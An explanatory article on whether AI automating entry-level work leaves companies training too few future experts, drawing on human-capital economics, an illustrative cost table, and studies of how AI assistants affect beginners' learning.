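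Neely points out that juniors learn what to question in results by writing such queries and defending them. Suppose a query counts customers with two accounts twice, which makes sales look 5% higher than they are. A junior who presents that figure to a sceptical manager will remember to check for duplicates, but an executive who gets it from an AI system may never discover the mistake. McCrory similarly told Axios that Claude can produce an overview of research in minutes, but that the overview's value depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it.

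At one law firm, AI could already draft some of the legal documents that junior lawyers used to write. The firm had juniors and seniors review the AI drafts together so that the juniors would still develop judgement, Huxiu reports.

This may teach some things better than the old method. A junior who hears a partner explain why a clause is dangerous probably learns more than one who gets a draft back covered in corrections. But the junior gets less practice deciding what a document needs before anything is written. It will take years to find out whether these lawyers become as capable as their seniors.

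Joint editing also takes up senior lawyers' expensive time, and it helps only the juniors the firm has already hired. Law firms have a strong reason to accept the cost, because they usually promote partners from within. The company without junior analysts can recruit experienced ones later, as long as other employers keep training them.

### Why companies may train too few people

In *Human Capital* (1964), the economist Gary Becker distinguished skills useful to a single employer, such as knowing its filing system, from general skills useful anywhere, such as checking a contract. A company that pays to teach a general skill may then have to raise the employee's salary to stop them from leaving. Becker concluded that in a competitive market employees would pay for general training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learned.

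Many juniors have in effect paid for their training by doing routine work for modest salaries. When AI can do that work cheaply, juniors have less to offer in return for it. The table gives an invented example of a company's finances in each of the two years it takes to train an analyst.

| Each year of training | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the junior's work | $70,000 | $40,000 |
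| Cost of seniors' time | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Junior's salary | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Company's loss | $10,000 | $40,000 |

Suppose the trained analyst then brings in $110,000 a year and earns a $100,000 salary, which leaves the company $10,000 a year. The company needed two years to recover its training costs before AI, and now needs eight. If analysts typically stay for three years after training, the company used to gain $10,000 on each one and now loses $50,000, so it stops hiring them.

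Training may still be well worth it for the economy. Suppose the analyst would produce $50,000 a year in another job. During training, the analyst adds only $20,000 a year after the cost of seniors' time, so two years of training cost $60,000 in lost output. One year of skilled work makes that up, and the analyst may have 35 more years to work. But most of the benefit goes to the analyst and later employers, not to the company that paid for the training. The analyst could make the job worth offering again by accepting $35,000 a year during training, but many graduates couldn't afford to.

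In practice, companies do pay for some general training. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke studied German apprenticeships in *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998) and argued that an employer knows how good its trained workers are, while other companies have to guess. Those companies therefore offer lower salaries, which lets the employer keep some of the benefit of the training. In the example, the part it keeps is the $10,000 a year.

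Competition from other companies reduces that benefit. If a rival that trains nobody offers the analyst $105,000 and the company matches it, the company keeps only $5,000 a year and needs 16 years to recover its costs. Hiring analysts whom other companies have trained would be cheaper. Anthropic does roughly this when it recruits experienced engineers trained elsewhere. One company can do this for a long time, but if every company did, there would eventually be too few experienced people to hire.

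A shortage of experienced workers would raise their salaries, which might persuade companies, or young people themselves, to pay for training again. But if it takes eight years to become a good claims specialist, a company that notices the shortage in 2034 can't fill it from its own trainees until 2042.

The severity of the shortage depends mostly on how long the cuts last. In a profession where people work for 30 years and equal numbers normally start each year, a 20% cut in hiring for five years would remove the equivalent of one year's beginners, or about 3% of the workforce. That is manageable, though there would be a fifth fewer people to promote from those years. A permanent cut would eventually make the profession 20% smaller.

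Enrique Ide modelled this problem in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025). The paper is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to write down and that beginners learn by working with experts. When AI lets experts work without beginners, companies produce more in the short run but pass on less knowledge.

In Ide's model, employers automate more entry-level work than is good for society, because some of the harm from leaving the next generation less skilled falls on others. This slows long-run growth, in some cases enough to leave people worse off overall. AI assistants can partly make up for this by helping people who missed out on early experience, but they can also give juniors less reason to learn those skills.

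These results follow from the model's assumptions, two of which are open to serious doubt. Routine work may teach less than senior people think. A junior who has updated 50 spreadsheets probably learns little from the next 500. AI may also be able to do experts' work before any shortage of experts arrives. In that case companies wouldn't need the experts they failed to train, but young people would find it even harder to get skilled work.

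### Whether AI can train beginners

The World Economic Forum (2026) argues more optimistically that AI gives newcomers instant access to expertise that used to take years to gain, so they can move into better jobs sooner. Staff at IBM also want companies to keep investing in junior talent, but for almost the opposite reason. In an article on IBM's website, McConnon quotes one of them as saying that AI "can't develop the next generation of technical leaders". Both arguments are opinions, and IBM, like Anthropic, sells AI, but researchers have tested parts of the claim about learning.

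The best evidence that AI helps beginners comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company. The company introduced an AI assistant gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet. The assistant suggested replies during chats and was trained partly on the best agents' conversations. With it, agents solved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced agents improved much more.

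Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. They also seem to have learned from it. When the assistant temporarily stopped working, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it.

Programmers in another experiment learned less with AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an Anthropic study, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. The half who could use an AI assistant finished slightly sooner, but the difference may have been due to chance. They averaged 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those who worked without AI. Those who asked the assistant for explanations generally scored higher than those who let it write the code.

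The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the support agents still had to read each suggestion, decide whether to use it and deal with the customer, whereas many of the programmers could finish without understanding the code. The law firm's arrangement resembles the better use of AI in both studies, because the junior lawyer has to work out why the draft should change. Neither study lasted long enough to show whether people can become experts by working with AI.

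AI may also let beginners take on harder work. The chemical-plant employees and the former airport manager who built their own software were new to programming, but they knew their trades well enough to tell whether it worked. A recent graduate could build the plant's monitoring program and not notice if it reported impossible filtration rates.

Employers are looking for skill with AI tools. 华尔街见闻 reports that mentions of it on Anthropic's interview score cards rose from about 5% to 15% for technical jobs and from 7% to 28% for other jobs. A graduate can learn this skill at home, but interviewers for technical jobs also paid more attention to autonomy and judgement, which are much harder to demonstrate without work experience.

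Even if AI helps beginners learn faster, companies won't necessarily hire more of them. Faster learning makes each recruit cheaper to train and so a better investment, but it comes with higher output per worker, so a company needs fewer recruits. With the 15% gain from the customer-support study, 87 agents could do the work of 100. ADP's payroll records also show employment of people aged 22 to 25 falling in customer service, among other occupations.
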